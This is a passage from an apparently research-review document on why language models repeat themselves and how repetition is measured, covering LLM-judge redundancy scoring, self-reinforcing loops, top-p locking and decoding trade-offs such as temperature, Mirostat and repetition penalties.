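Doubling the length of the blocks raised the modelled entropy by 40% for GPT-5 and by 29% for human texts of similar length, so blocks became distinct faster as they got longer in GPT-5's stories than in the human texts. In GPT-3.5's stories, they became distinct more slowly than in the human texts. The human texts also varied two to three times as much among themselves as each model's stories did.

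Tanaka-Ishii interprets the reuse in human writing as a sign of structure. A novel keeps returning to people, places and expressions it has already introduced, and the newer models seem to do this less. If that is right, a low repetition score isn't always a good sign, because it could come from a text that seldom builds on its earlier parts.

The study does not test this explanation, and others are possible. The Gutenberg texts are mostly much older than the prose the models imitate, and all the models come from one company. Counting characters also can't show whether GPT-5 repeated ideas in new words, as human readers found GPT-3 did. β was lower when the models wrote scientific articles instead of stories, so it depends on genre too.

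### Comparing paragraphs for repeated ideas

In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured semantic repetition in AI-written research reports by having a language model compare paragraphs. They explain that the systems that write these reports often rely too heavily on a few sources and reuse the same material in several sections with slightly different wording.

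The method has three steps:

1. A program splits the report into paragraphs.
2. GPT-4o reads the paragraphs two at a time and gives each pair a score from 0 to 4, where 4 means almost no repetition.
3. The program averages the scores.

For n pairs, the score for the whole report is:

Score = (1/n) × (score of pair 1 + … + score of pair n)

The instructions count a repeated opinion, example or conclusion as repetition even if the wording is different. Two paragraphs on related topics are not repetitive if they say different things, and neither is a paragraph that extends an earlier one. The instructions include examples for each score:

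| Score | Example pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | Two identical paragraphs about teamwork |
| 1 | The same paragraph about teamwork and a close paraphrase |
| 2 | Two paragraphs that share a point about solving problems together, but each add others |
| 3 | Two paragraphs that use the Boston Marathon as an example, one of physical endurance and the other of mental resilience |
| 4 | One paragraph about teamwork and creativity, and another about resolving conflicts |

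Scores for pairs of paragraphs can detect a paraphrase that shares no four-word sequence with the original, but averaging them hides most of the repetition. A report with 30 paragraphs has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. If three pairs are exact duplicates that score 0 and the rest get a perfect 4, the average is (432 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 435, or about 3.97.

An even worse report, whose second half copied the first half paragraph by paragraph, would also score well. It would have 15 duplicated pairs of paragraphs and 420 pairs with perfect scores, for an overall score of 3.86. That is higher than the average score of any system that Fan and colleagues tested.

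The number of pairs grows so quickly that the researchers scored at most 30 per report. If they drew 30 of the 435 pairs at random, they would have an 81% chance of missing all three duplicates and giving the report a perfect 4.

Averaging each paragraph's lowest score would be more sensitive. The report with three duplicated pairs, involving six different paragraphs, would get 3.2, and the half-copied report would get 0. But a single mistaken score from the judge would matter much more.

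In August and September 2025, the researchers collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems.

| System | Average length in tokens | Redundancy score (4 is best) | Clarity score (4 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 | 3.50 |

Redundancy was lowest in the shortest reports and highest in the longest, though four systems are too few to establish a general rule. A few exact copies barely affect the average, so a score like Gemini's 3.15 must come from some overlap in many of the pairs.

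Three experts scored 120 reports to check the judge. The judge's redundancy scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 0.31 points. The judge may do worse on new reports, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions to fit the experts' scores on these same 120. The error is also larger than the difference between Perplexity and OpenAI. Averaging over 100 reports would reduce random errors, but not a tendency to misjudge one system's style.

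In a second check, experts ranked three reports for each of 120 questions, and the automatic rankings agreed with theirs 61% of the time. This is consistent with 220 of the 360 reports getting the same rank from both, compared with a third expected by chance. The automatic rankings combined redundancy with other qualities, so this check doesn't measure how well the judge detects redundancy alone.

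### Judging a whole text at once

Fan and colleagues compared paragraphs because, they say, a model that reads a complete report often misses subtle redundancy. They don't report testing this directly, but some of their results hint at it. GPT-4o also read the complete reports and scored their clarity, with instructions to give a 4 only if there was no redundancy. It gave Gemini the highest average, even though Gemini's paragraphs overlapped the most. This is weak evidence, because clarity also includes grammar and style, and the four averages are close together.

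A judge that gives one overall score is likely to miss repetition because it has no list of paragraphs to compare, and a repeated paragraph can be accurate and well written on its own. If the judge is also supposed to reward comprehensive coverage, it may count a second discussion of the same point as extra depth.

Simpler automatic scores can have a similar weakness. ROUGE, for example, measures how many words a text shares with a reference text. Argese and colleagues cite research in which repeating correct content raised the score without adding any facts.

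Most of the recent tests of model judges measure their preference for length, which is easier to study than their tolerance of redundancy. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarized 200 newspaper articles about science, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the models had to keep to a set length, that share fell to 57%.

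A longer summary can contain more information, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. Enforcing a set length may also have changed what the summaries covered. The results link the judges' choices to length, but they don't show that the judges rewarded repetition.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) came closer to testing padding. A model wrote short answers and then expanded them from an average of 64 words to 178. The two versions were meant to be equally good, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The score below is the share of the 50 pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

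| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Three of the five judges favored longer answers, while Claude slightly favored shorter ones. All five usually recognized when length was useful. In another test, Soumik cut long answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the full version in 88% to 100% of cases. Some of the expanded answers in the first test may have explained a point better, in which case a judge could reasonably have preferred them.

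These five judges are from 2024 and 2025. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* provides more recent and more direct evidence, since its AI reviewers favored qualifications that were mostly redundant. A stricter test would add a paraphrase of a point already in the text and check whether the score goes up.

### Repetition that is useful

A measure of repetition measures redundancy only if it excludes repetition that serves a purpose. A summary repeats the main points so that the reader can see them together. A refrain can take on a new meaning as the story around it changes. A reminder helps when the reader needs a fact from much earlier, as when a medical report repeats a drug's half-life just before using it to calculate a dose.

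One way to tell the difference is to delete the later passage and ask what the reader would lose. If the second mention of the half-life were deleted, the reader would have to search for the first to follow the calculation. If the report gives the same finding under three headings and draws the same conclusion each time, deleting two of the passages loses nothing.

The distance between the repeated sentences also matters. Sentence 5 of the Harrow Street passage is redundant because the reader saw the same words three sentences earlier. The same sentence in the tenth chapter of a novel could remind the reader what the room looks like before a fire destroys it. A judge given only the two sentences can't distinguish these cases, because its input doesn't show how far apart they are or what comes next.

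Fan and colleagues allow for some useful repetition. Besides the exceptions in the judge's instructions, they leave out the first and last paragraphs of each report, since introductions and conclusions normally overlap with the rest. Summaries at the end of sections can still lower the score, while a report loses no points if its last paragraph merely repeats its first.

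## Why models repeat themselves

Research on the causes of repetition has focused on verbatim loops. Once a loop has begun, the repeated text makes further repetition more likely. Several studies have measured this effect, but researchers still disagree about what causes the first repetition.

### Each copy makes the next more likely

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) wrote 100 copies of a sentence in a row and had a model with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, predict every token. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they could compare the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. They ran the test on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

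When a sentence was repeated, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable the second time. Their probabilities kept rising with further copies and then leveled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It doesn't depend on the sentence making sense. In a random string that began "fría backed rounds Manganiello", the probability of "rounds" also rose with each copy.

Initially probable sentences gained probability faster and reached higher levels. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so easily.

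Models probably repeat themselves because copying is usually a good way to predict text. If a story has introduced Michael Johnson, "Johnson" will probably follow the next "Michael" too. A model that has learned this shortcut will also apply it to whole sentences, although people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row. Each extra copy gives the model another match that points to the same next token.

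A few repetitive texts in the training data can strengthen the effect. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on walks through a network of points, with a 30% chance of returning to the start at each step. They then replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only went back and forth. As a walk kept returning to the start, the model's probability of returning again rose toward 1, whereas it stayed roughly constant when the model was trained without these examples.

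So few examples are enough because an ordinary walk rarely returns many times in a row. Its probability of returning six times in a row is 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007, which is less than the 0.001 share of walks that only go back and forth. After six returns, a good predictor should therefore predict a seventh.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) found the same effect in 11 newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After 200 copies of a typical sentence, the odds in favor of the next token in the loop ranged from about 400 to 1 in one model to more than 60 million to 1 in another.

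In these experiments the researchers wrote the copies themselves. *Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) looked for self-reinforcement in text that GPT-2 XL generated. It counted four-token sequences that recurred with a higher average probability than before. These made up 38% of all sequences under greedy decoding, 5% under top-k sampling with k = 5, and 2% under top-p sampling with p = 0.95. The measure also depends on how often sequences recur, so self-reinforcement alone does not explain the differences.

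Models that don't write one token at a time can also have this kind of feedback. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several rounds, and some of them receive their own previous estimate of the text as an input. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening this input made the output more repetitive.

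### What causes the first repetition

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five collections by how often two-word sequences were repeated, divided each collection into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitive text. Under greedy decoding, their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

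The researchers then trained models on complete collections while randomly hiding repeated sequences from them. These models repeated themselves much less. Because this experiment changed the training, it is better evidence of a cause than the correlation is. But hiding earlier occurrences of a phrase also gives the model less practice in copying, so the result supports an explanation based on copying as much as one based on data.

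Li and colleagues also trained Llama 2 further on sets of instructions and responses, including Alpaca, a standard set, and one they built from Wikipedia text.

| Further training | Repeated two-word sequences in training data | Repeated two-word sequences in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Training on the least repetitive dataset produced the least repetitive output. However, Alpaca differs from the Wikipedia dataset in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of repetition in the training data.

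Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, offer an explanation based on which words follow which. They analyze a simplified model that chooses each word from the previous word alone. If such a model always picks the most probable next word, it must loop once any word repeats, because the same word always leads to the same next word.

Fu and colleagues argue that some words make repetition especially likely because they have a high probability of following many other words. They call the sum of these probabilities a word's inflow. If "the" follows "of" with a probability of 0.4 and follows "in" and "on" with 0.3 each, its inflow from these three words is 1.0. To reduce repetition, they merge pairs such as "of the" into single words, which lowers the inflow.

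This explanation cannot account for self-reinforcement, because a model that predicts each word from only the previous one would give the tenth copy of a sentence the same probability as the first. Li and colleagues also tested the remedy and found that merging only the pairs repeated in the training texts worked as well as merging all the high-inflow pairs, while merging an equally large random selection did not. This suggests the remedy works by removing repetition from the training data.

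Other researchers attribute repetition to the training objective. Because pretraining uses human-written text as the context, a model never has to continue a loop of its own and is not penalized for starting one. One proposed remedy, unlikelihood training, penalizes a model for giving high probability to tokens that have already appeared. Another method, by Xu and colleagues, trains a model on artificial loops to make each further copy less probable. Both methods reduce repetition, but they are weak evidence about the original cause, because penalizing repetition during training could reduce it whatever the cause.

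### More than one mechanism

Repetition may also have several causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared two ways of getting the same loop from Pythia, a family of openly available models. They first had a model continue the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences using greedy decoding, and 82% of the continuations became repetitive. They then put each repeated passage twice in a new prompt, which led the model to copy it.

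The model gave the same words different probabilities in the two conditions. After the natural openings, the repeated tokens had high probabilities from the beginning. In the copying condition, their probabilities started low and rose steeply after the second copy. Some of this difference may come from prompt selection, because the natural set contained only openings that had already led to repetition.

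The researchers also examined the model's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They estimated whether each head's output favored the next token of the loop or the strongest alternative. Some heads favored the loop in both conditions, but in the natural condition they became fully active only after two repetitions. Others favored the loop in only one condition.

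These results fit a two-stage process in which something other than copying produces the first repetitions and copying then sustains them. The evidence is indirect, because a head that promotes the loop may not be necessary for it. Testing this would require switching the head off and checking whether the loop stops.

### A comparison of 17 models

If training data determined how much a model repeats, models with the same data should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested a version of this prediction on 17 existing models. The method has three steps:

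1. Give the model two random tokens and take its most probable next token.
2. Keep only the last two tokens and repeat the process.
3. Check whether the sequence ends in one token that follows itself forever.

Vera Zúñiga did this from 96 starting points for each model. A model counts as a funnel if at least 30% of its sequences end in such a token and at least 30% end in the same one. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

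Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and learned from the same collection of text, the Pile, but 43% of Pythia-160M's sequences ended in a self-repeating token, compared with 5% of GPT-Neo-125M's. The difference persisted in larger versions of both models. Both are also transformers, the standard design for language models, so training data, size and type of network don't fully determine how often a model repeats itself.

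In the study, the most common final token had a high inflow in 12 of 13 models. But common words tend to have high inflow, and the pattern disappeared when Vera Zúñiga compared each token with others of similar frequency.

The comparison cannot show what does cause the difference, because Pythia and GPT-Neo also differ in how they split text into tokens and in details of their training. It also cannot refute the experiments by Li and colleagues, who changed the training data and observed the result. Finally, the results may not apply to ordinary writing, because limiting a model to two tokens of context is very unusual. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, the self-repeating endings disappeared in four of six models.

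### Repetition as a fallback

Models may also repeat themselves when they have no good continuation. Ivgi and colleagues proposed this explanation in *From Loops to Oops* (2024). As Mahaut and Franzon summarize it, models that are uncertain about the next token, for example because they lack the relevant knowledge, fall back on simpler behavior. Smaller models tend to repeat themselves, while larger models with more training tend to invent something.

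Pipis and colleagues show how ordinary training could lead to this. Suppose that at some point in a text, the right next step depends on the context, and there are n possible steps. The training texts take the right step with probability 1 − p and repeat something with probability p. A model that cannot tell which step is right does best by dividing the probability equally among them:

probability of each possible step = (1 − p) / n

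probability of repeating = p

If repeating has probability p = 0.3 and n = 5 possible next steps share the remaining 0.7 equally, each step gets 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore repeats, even though the training texts moved forward 70% of the time. When the model comes back to the same point, the probabilities are the same and it repeats again.

The researchers reproduced this in their small network, where the walker had to choose among five paths, only one of which led to the goal. Under greedy decoding, the model kept going back to the start and reached the goal in about 5% of cases, although a random choice of path would have succeeded 20% of the time. When they shortened the paths, the right choice became easier to learn and the loops disappeared.

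Tests on larger models fit the same explanation. Pipis and colleagues gave problems from a mathematics competition to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. One of them, OpenThinker3-1.5B, had learned from the output of a larger model, QwQ-32B. Under greedy decoding, the smaller model looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. It also looped in 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Both models were exposed to much the same kind of reasoning, so the smaller model's loops probably come from what it failed to learn.

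A model can be uncertain about how to make progress and still give a high probability to repeating, so this account is compatible with the high confidence that Mahaut and Franzon measured. In the example above, repeating is the most probable option because the model is uncertain about the others.

### Why loops do not end

Chen and Wang studied what happens after a loop has begun. At each token, the decoder either continues the loop or leaves it. Multiplying the probabilities of continuing at every token gives Q, the probability of completing one more repetition. The probability of at least m more repetitions is then:

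P(m more) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

If a model is repeating a 20-token sentence and gives each token a probability of 0.99, the probability of one more repetition is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The probability of ten more is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Under pure sampling, this loop would probably end soon.

With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, by contrast, the loop token's probability of 0.99 already exceeds the threshold, so the decoder discards every other token and raises the loop token's probability to 1. The loop then cannot end before the length limit. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. At this setting, a position is locked whenever the loop token has a probability of at least 0.9.

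A low temperature has a similar but weaker effect. The table assumes that a single rival token has the remaining probability of 0.01.

| Decoding | Each token | One more repetition | Ten more repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 0.9995 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If even one token in the repeated sentence is uncertain, the model can still leave the loop. Suppose that 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.85, with a rival at 0.06. Top-p sampling now keeps both tokens at that position and rescales the probability of the loop token to 0.85 / 0.91, or 0.93. Ten more repetitions have a probability of about 0.51, compared with 0.03 under pure sampling. But self-reinforcement keeps raising the 0.85, and once it reaches 0.9, top-p sampling drops the rival and the model can no longer leave the loop.

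Chen and Wang checked how often this happens by repeating sentences and other short passages up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repetitions they measured, compared with none under pure sampling.

Locking is only one reason loops last so long. The researchers also had two models each write 360 structured texts, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens per text. The table shows how many texts ended in a loop that ran to the limit.

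| Decoding | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Recommended settings (temperature 0.6 with top-p) | 59 | 54 |

Lowering the temperature affected repetition much more than adding top-p sampling did. If sampling isn't truncated, every loop must eventually end, but a text may reach its length limit first.

A large enough penalty on repeated tokens can let a model leave a loop, but a fixed penalty only raises the probability above which a token is locked in. For example, subtracting 2 from the loop token's score raises this threshold from 0.9 to about 0.985, so a token with a probability of 0.99 stays locked in. Self-reinforcement can also push other tokens past the new threshold. A penalty that grows with each repetition avoids this problem, although penalties can also damage text that requires repetition.

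DRY, a widely used repetition penalty described in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), grows with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, it restarts its count after a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang found that this lets some loops escape the penalty. In their tests on six models, all 199 loops that persisted under DRY had at most seven tokens between such marks. When they added a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions, no loop ran to the limit in 1,800 structured texts, compared with 150 under DRY alone.

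### How often models loop

Chen and Wang counted text as a loop when a passage of at least four tokens occurred five or more times in a row and the copies together covered at least 60 tokens. With the recommended settings, loops were much more common in structured output than in prose.

| Model | Structured prompts | Prose prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 7.2% |
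| Qwen3-8B | 25.0% | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 33.6% | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.1% | not tested |

Structured output may loop more because repetition is part of the format. Every record in a list of customers has the same labels in the same order, so a model can correctly copy most of the previous record and change only the few tokens that differ.

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, found repetition in a system that explains the code of financial software. The model listed a few valid rules or method names, then repeated one until it reached the output limit. This happened in 75% to 80% of their runs, and processing took between 40 and 160 minutes instead of about 28. The system used greedy decoding, so the rate is probably much higher than it would be with sampling.

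Larger models seem to loop less. On one set of prompts, Chen and Wang found loops in 15.6% of texts by Qwen3-4B and 4.5% of those by a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. But recent models still sometimes repeat themselves. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself while reasoning in two of ten attempts at a long task in Chinese. Three earlier attempts had produced no repetition, but a test that short would miss the problem about half the time if the true rate were 20%.

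### Repeated ideas

Reasoning models provide the best evidence on how semantic repetition can develop, because they often return to the same thought several times before they answer. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as logical paradoxes and square roots to be calculated to hundreds of digits. They counted repeated digits separately from repeated statements.

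| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of statements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

The two commercial models in the table never looped on two other sets of difficult questions. This suggests that verbatim loops were already rare in the strongest 2025 models, except on problems chosen to cause them.

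Duan and colleagues then examined what happened before a loop of statements by sorting the model's sentences into 200 groups based on its internal activity. Well before the words began to repeat, the sentences started to cycle through the same few groups. During this period, the model often began sentences with "But" or "Wait" and tried the problem again.

A program that monitored this activity detected 64% to 76% of the loops, depending on the model, typically about 40 sentences in advance. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of the texts that never looped. The researchers interpret the early pattern as semantic repetition, which is plausible, but two sentences could also fall into the same group because they have a similar form, as most sentences beginning with "But wait" do.

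Pipis and colleagues describe a case that is easier to interpret. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair letters into two-letter words and sort them. The model worked out several times, with different phrasing, that each word consists of a sorted pair. It only later began to repeat one statement of this fact verbatim. When the researchers had QwQ-32B continue from just before the final loop, it made progress on the problem.

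On another problem, the model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Copying may have played a part, but another experiment by Pipis and colleagues shows that models can repeat themselves without it. They changed their network so that all five paths looked equally promising, and the walker went back to the start whenever it chose the wrong one. The ideal model would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model gave some paths slightly higher probabilities than others, and these changed little from one visit to the next. Under greedy decoding, it therefore took its most probable path almost 12 times per walk on average.

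The path the model ranked second also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits. It never took that path, so it cannot have been copying an earlier choice. When the researchers changed the training walks to favor paths the walker had not yet tried, the loops disappeared.

A similar process could produce redundancy in a long report. If three sections each discuss a new technology, the most probable remark in each may be that the technology is expensive. The model could then make this remark three times in different words, without copying from its earlier text. To avoid this, it would have to learn that a point becomes less appropriate after it appears in the text. Models should learn this to some extent from human writing, but no one has shown how well they do.

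Explanations based on copied words apply less clearly when a model repeats an idea in different words. The formula for the survival of a loop doesn't apply, because it requires a fixed sequence of tokens. An idea can be worded in many ways, so a penalty on one wording may lead the model to another. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) studies this kind of repetition in debates by comparing arguments instead of words.

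The experiments on self-reinforcement, training data and locking all concern repeated words, while the long texts of strong models mostly repeat ideas, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. Evidence from reasoning traces comes closer, but these are working notes on problems with a definite answer, where repeating an idea can be useful. A direct test would adapt the experiment by Xu and colleagues by stating a point once, twice or five times in different words, having the model continue the essay many times, and counting how often it makes the point again. If the count rose with the number of earlier statements, ideas would reinforce themselves as sentences do. If it fell but stayed higher than in human writing, the model would be keeping track of what the text had already covered, but not well enough.

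## The trade-off between repetition, fluency and coherence

Users can make a model repeat itself less by making the decoding more random or by penalizing words that have already appeared. Either change can harm the text in other ways, which people often describe as a trade-off between repetition, fluency and coherence. That description covers three separate claims:

- Less randomness leads to repetition, and more randomness makes the text drift off its subject.
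- Fluent sentences can hide a lack of coherence.
- Suppressing repetition can make a text less coherent.

### Boredom and confusion in GPT-2

In 2020, Basu and colleagues had the smallest version of GPT-2 write 200-token texts under many settings of top-k, top-p and temperature, which control the randomness of sampling. They then calculated each text's cross-entropy and its share of repeated tokens. Repetition fell almost linearly as cross-entropy rose, and texts with the same cross-entropy had about the same amount of repetition whichever setting the researchers had changed. Repetition of longer sequences nearly disappeared above a cross-entropy of 3 bits per token, while single words kept recurring, as they do in any text.

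Repeated words are easy to predict, which partly explains this relationship. When GPT-2 wrote longer texts of 900 tokens with a small k or p, the cross-entropy kept falling and the text became more and more repetitive, which Basu and colleagues call the "boredom trap". With a large k or p, the cross-entropy kept rising and the text became incoherent, which they call the "confusion trap".

When GPT-2 continued a passage about Alan Turing with p = 0.4, it kept repeating one sentence about a naval cipher, at an average surprise of 1.5 bits per token. With p = 1, the average was 6.3 bits, and the text drifted from a list of publishers to Birmingham City Police and then to "Jim Gilmore and its wife".

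The researchers' remedy, Mirostat, works like a thermostat. The user chooses a target surprise, τ, and the program does the following for each token:

1. It estimates how steeply the probabilities fall from the most likely token to the least likely. It assumes that the probability of the token ranked i is proportional to 1/iˢ, and estimates s.
2. It calculates k from s and a control value, μ, which starts at 2τ.
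3. It draws a token from the k most probable ones.
4. It subtracts the target from the surprise of that token to get the error.
5. It lowers μ if the token was too surprising and raises μ if the token was too predictable.

The formula for k, with a vocabulary of N tokens and ε = s − 1, is:

k = (ε × 2^μ / (1 − N^−ε))^(1/s)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, s = 1.1 and a target of 3 bits, μ starts at 6 and the decoder chooses among about 8 tokens. It chooses among about 4 if μ falls to 5 and about 15 if μ rises to 7.

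The cross-entropy of Mirostat's texts reached the target within a few tokens and stayed there. Basu and colleagues had 43 people rate texts generated with targets between 2.5 and 5 bits. Texts with a target of 3 bits got the best ratings, but all the texts continued the same opening, so the best target may differ for other topics. Mirostat can't prevent repetition if the target is too low. With a target of 1.8 bits, GPT-2 wrote nearly the same sentence twice in a row.

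*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) casts some doubt on the value of feedback. In its experiments, GPT-2 and Pythia produced coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures, and for some prompts at no temperature. Adjusting the temperature by feedback removed exact loops, as did going back to the start of the loop and trying again, but neither method produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. The paper explains this by attributing the pull toward repetition to the context rather than the sampler. Feedback could still save users from having to find the best fixed temperature for each model.

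### Adding a second control

Dou and colleagues saw the same pattern in the errors that people marked in GPT-3's paragraphs. They tested 14 decoding settings, varying either the temperature or top-p, each with and without a frequency penalty. This penalty lowers a token's score in proportion to how often the token has already appeared:

new score = old score − α × number of earlier occurrences

Without the penalty (α = 0), more randomness led to more off-prompt errors and less redundancy. Redundancy fell by more than off-prompt errors rose, so the most random settings generally had the fewest errors overall. Greedy decoding had the most errors, more than the much smaller GPT-2 XL had under the study's standard settings.

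The full penalty (α = 1) reduced errors at every setting and reversed the order, so that greedy decoding now did best. This is probably because the penalty had already removed most of the repetition, so adding randomness brought little improvement but still caused drift. The trade-off is therefore strongest when randomness is the only control, and adding a second control can reduce both repetition and drift.

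This result may not apply to long texts, because each paragraph had at most 145 tokens and the penalty grows with every use of a word. "The" makes up about 5% of English text, so in a paragraph of 100 words it would occur about five times and its score would fall by about 5. At that rate, its score would fall by about 500 in a story of 10,000 words, and the model would have to stop using it long before the end.

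### Randomness in newer models

Low temperatures still cause loops in instruction-tuned models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) had 35 open models answer questions about collections of documents and counted responses that ran to the length limit. With 128,000 tokens of documents, 14.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses reached the limit at temperature 0, but only 2.1% did at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the rate was only 2.6% at temperature 0, but that was 48 times the rate at temperature 1. With 32,000 tokens, most models hardly looped at any temperature.

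Raising the temperature to 1 did little harm in this study. Most models' overall accuracy changed by only a few points between their best and worst temperatures. In 53% of the combinations of model, document length and hardware, at least one temperature above 0 led to fewer invented answers than temperature 0 did. However, a model has much less room to drift when answering factual questions than when writing a long story.

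Drift reappears at much higher temperatures. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) had base and instruction-tuned Qwen models write comments on news articles, and raised the temperature until both kinds of model produced incoherent or irrelevant comments. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested four models at a temperature of about 2. Repetition fell considerably, but so did accuracy for every model except the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose accuracy hardly changed.

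In a more direct comparison, Chen and Wang found that pure sampling at temperature 1 produced far fewer endless loops in structured output than the recommended settings did. They also counted how many of the requested items each model produced and how many were duplicates.

| Model and decoding | Duplicated items | Share of requested items produced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, recommended | 23.0% | 66.1% |
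| Llama-3.1-8B, pure sampling | 8.9% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, recommended | 28.1% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, pure sampling | 18.5% | 40.1% |

Pure sampling removed Llama's loops, but the model completed much less of the task. Qwen, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, repeated itself less and completed more under pure sampling. It failed to give an answer within the limit in 31% of its texts, compared with 38% under the recommended settings.

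Reasoning models can also lose accuracy when sampling has too little randomness. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, on mathematics problems with a token limit. Accuracy was highest at a temperature of 0.6, and at lower temperatures the model reconsidered the same step until it ran out of tokens.

Very low and very high temperatures still cause problems, but newer models tolerate a range of temperatures that includes their usual settings. The evidence comes from open models, mostly on short or structured tasks. A better test for long texts would be to have current models write the same stories at several temperatures and count both repetitions and contradictions.

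### Fluency without coherence

Improving a text's coherence does not necessarily make it less fluent, or vice versa. The two qualities can dissociate, meaning that one can be high while the other is low. If someone shuffled the paragraphs of a good essay, each sentence would be as fluent as before, but the essay would be much less coherent. Putting the paragraphs back in order would restore coherence without reducing fluency.

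Raters in Basu and colleagues' study scored both fluency and coherence highest at a target of 3 bits, which also counts against a trade-off between the two.

A reader who judges each sentence separately can miss incoherence in fluent text. Perplexity can mislead researchers in a similar way if they use it to score generated text. Usually, one model writes the text and a second model, the scorer, predicts it. The scorer's perplexity on the text is called generative perplexity, and a low value supposedly means that the text is good.

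Text that repeats in a loop gets an excellent perplexity score. Suppose a 20-token sentence has an average surprise of 5 bits per token the first time, for a perplexity of 2⁵ = 32. If the model repeats it 49 times and each copy averages 0.05 bits per token, the average for the whole text is (5 + 49 × 0.05) / 50, or about 0.15 bits per token, and the perplexity falls to about 1.1.

*RangeSWA* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in diffusion language models. The researchers had a model called ELF-M write texts longer than the 1,024 tokens it had been trained on, then tried their own method, also called RangeSWA, which changes which parts of the text the model attends to.

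| Length in tokens | ELF-M: perplexity | ELF-M: repeated four-word sequences | With RangeSWA: perplexity | With RangeSWA: repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.9 | 3.7% | 21.5 | 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 52.4 | 0.5% | 25.6 | 1.8% |
| 4,000 | 218.2 | 0.1% | 28.8 | 1.4% |
| 8,000 | 3.8 | 95.1% | 32.1 | 1.2% |

At 4,000 tokens, the unmodified model's text was very hard to predict and contained almost no repetition. At 8,000 tokens, it was almost entirely repetition, yet it had the lowest perplexity in the table. The method that prevented this collapse produced text with eight times the perplexity, so it would seem to have made the text worse if perplexity were the only measure.

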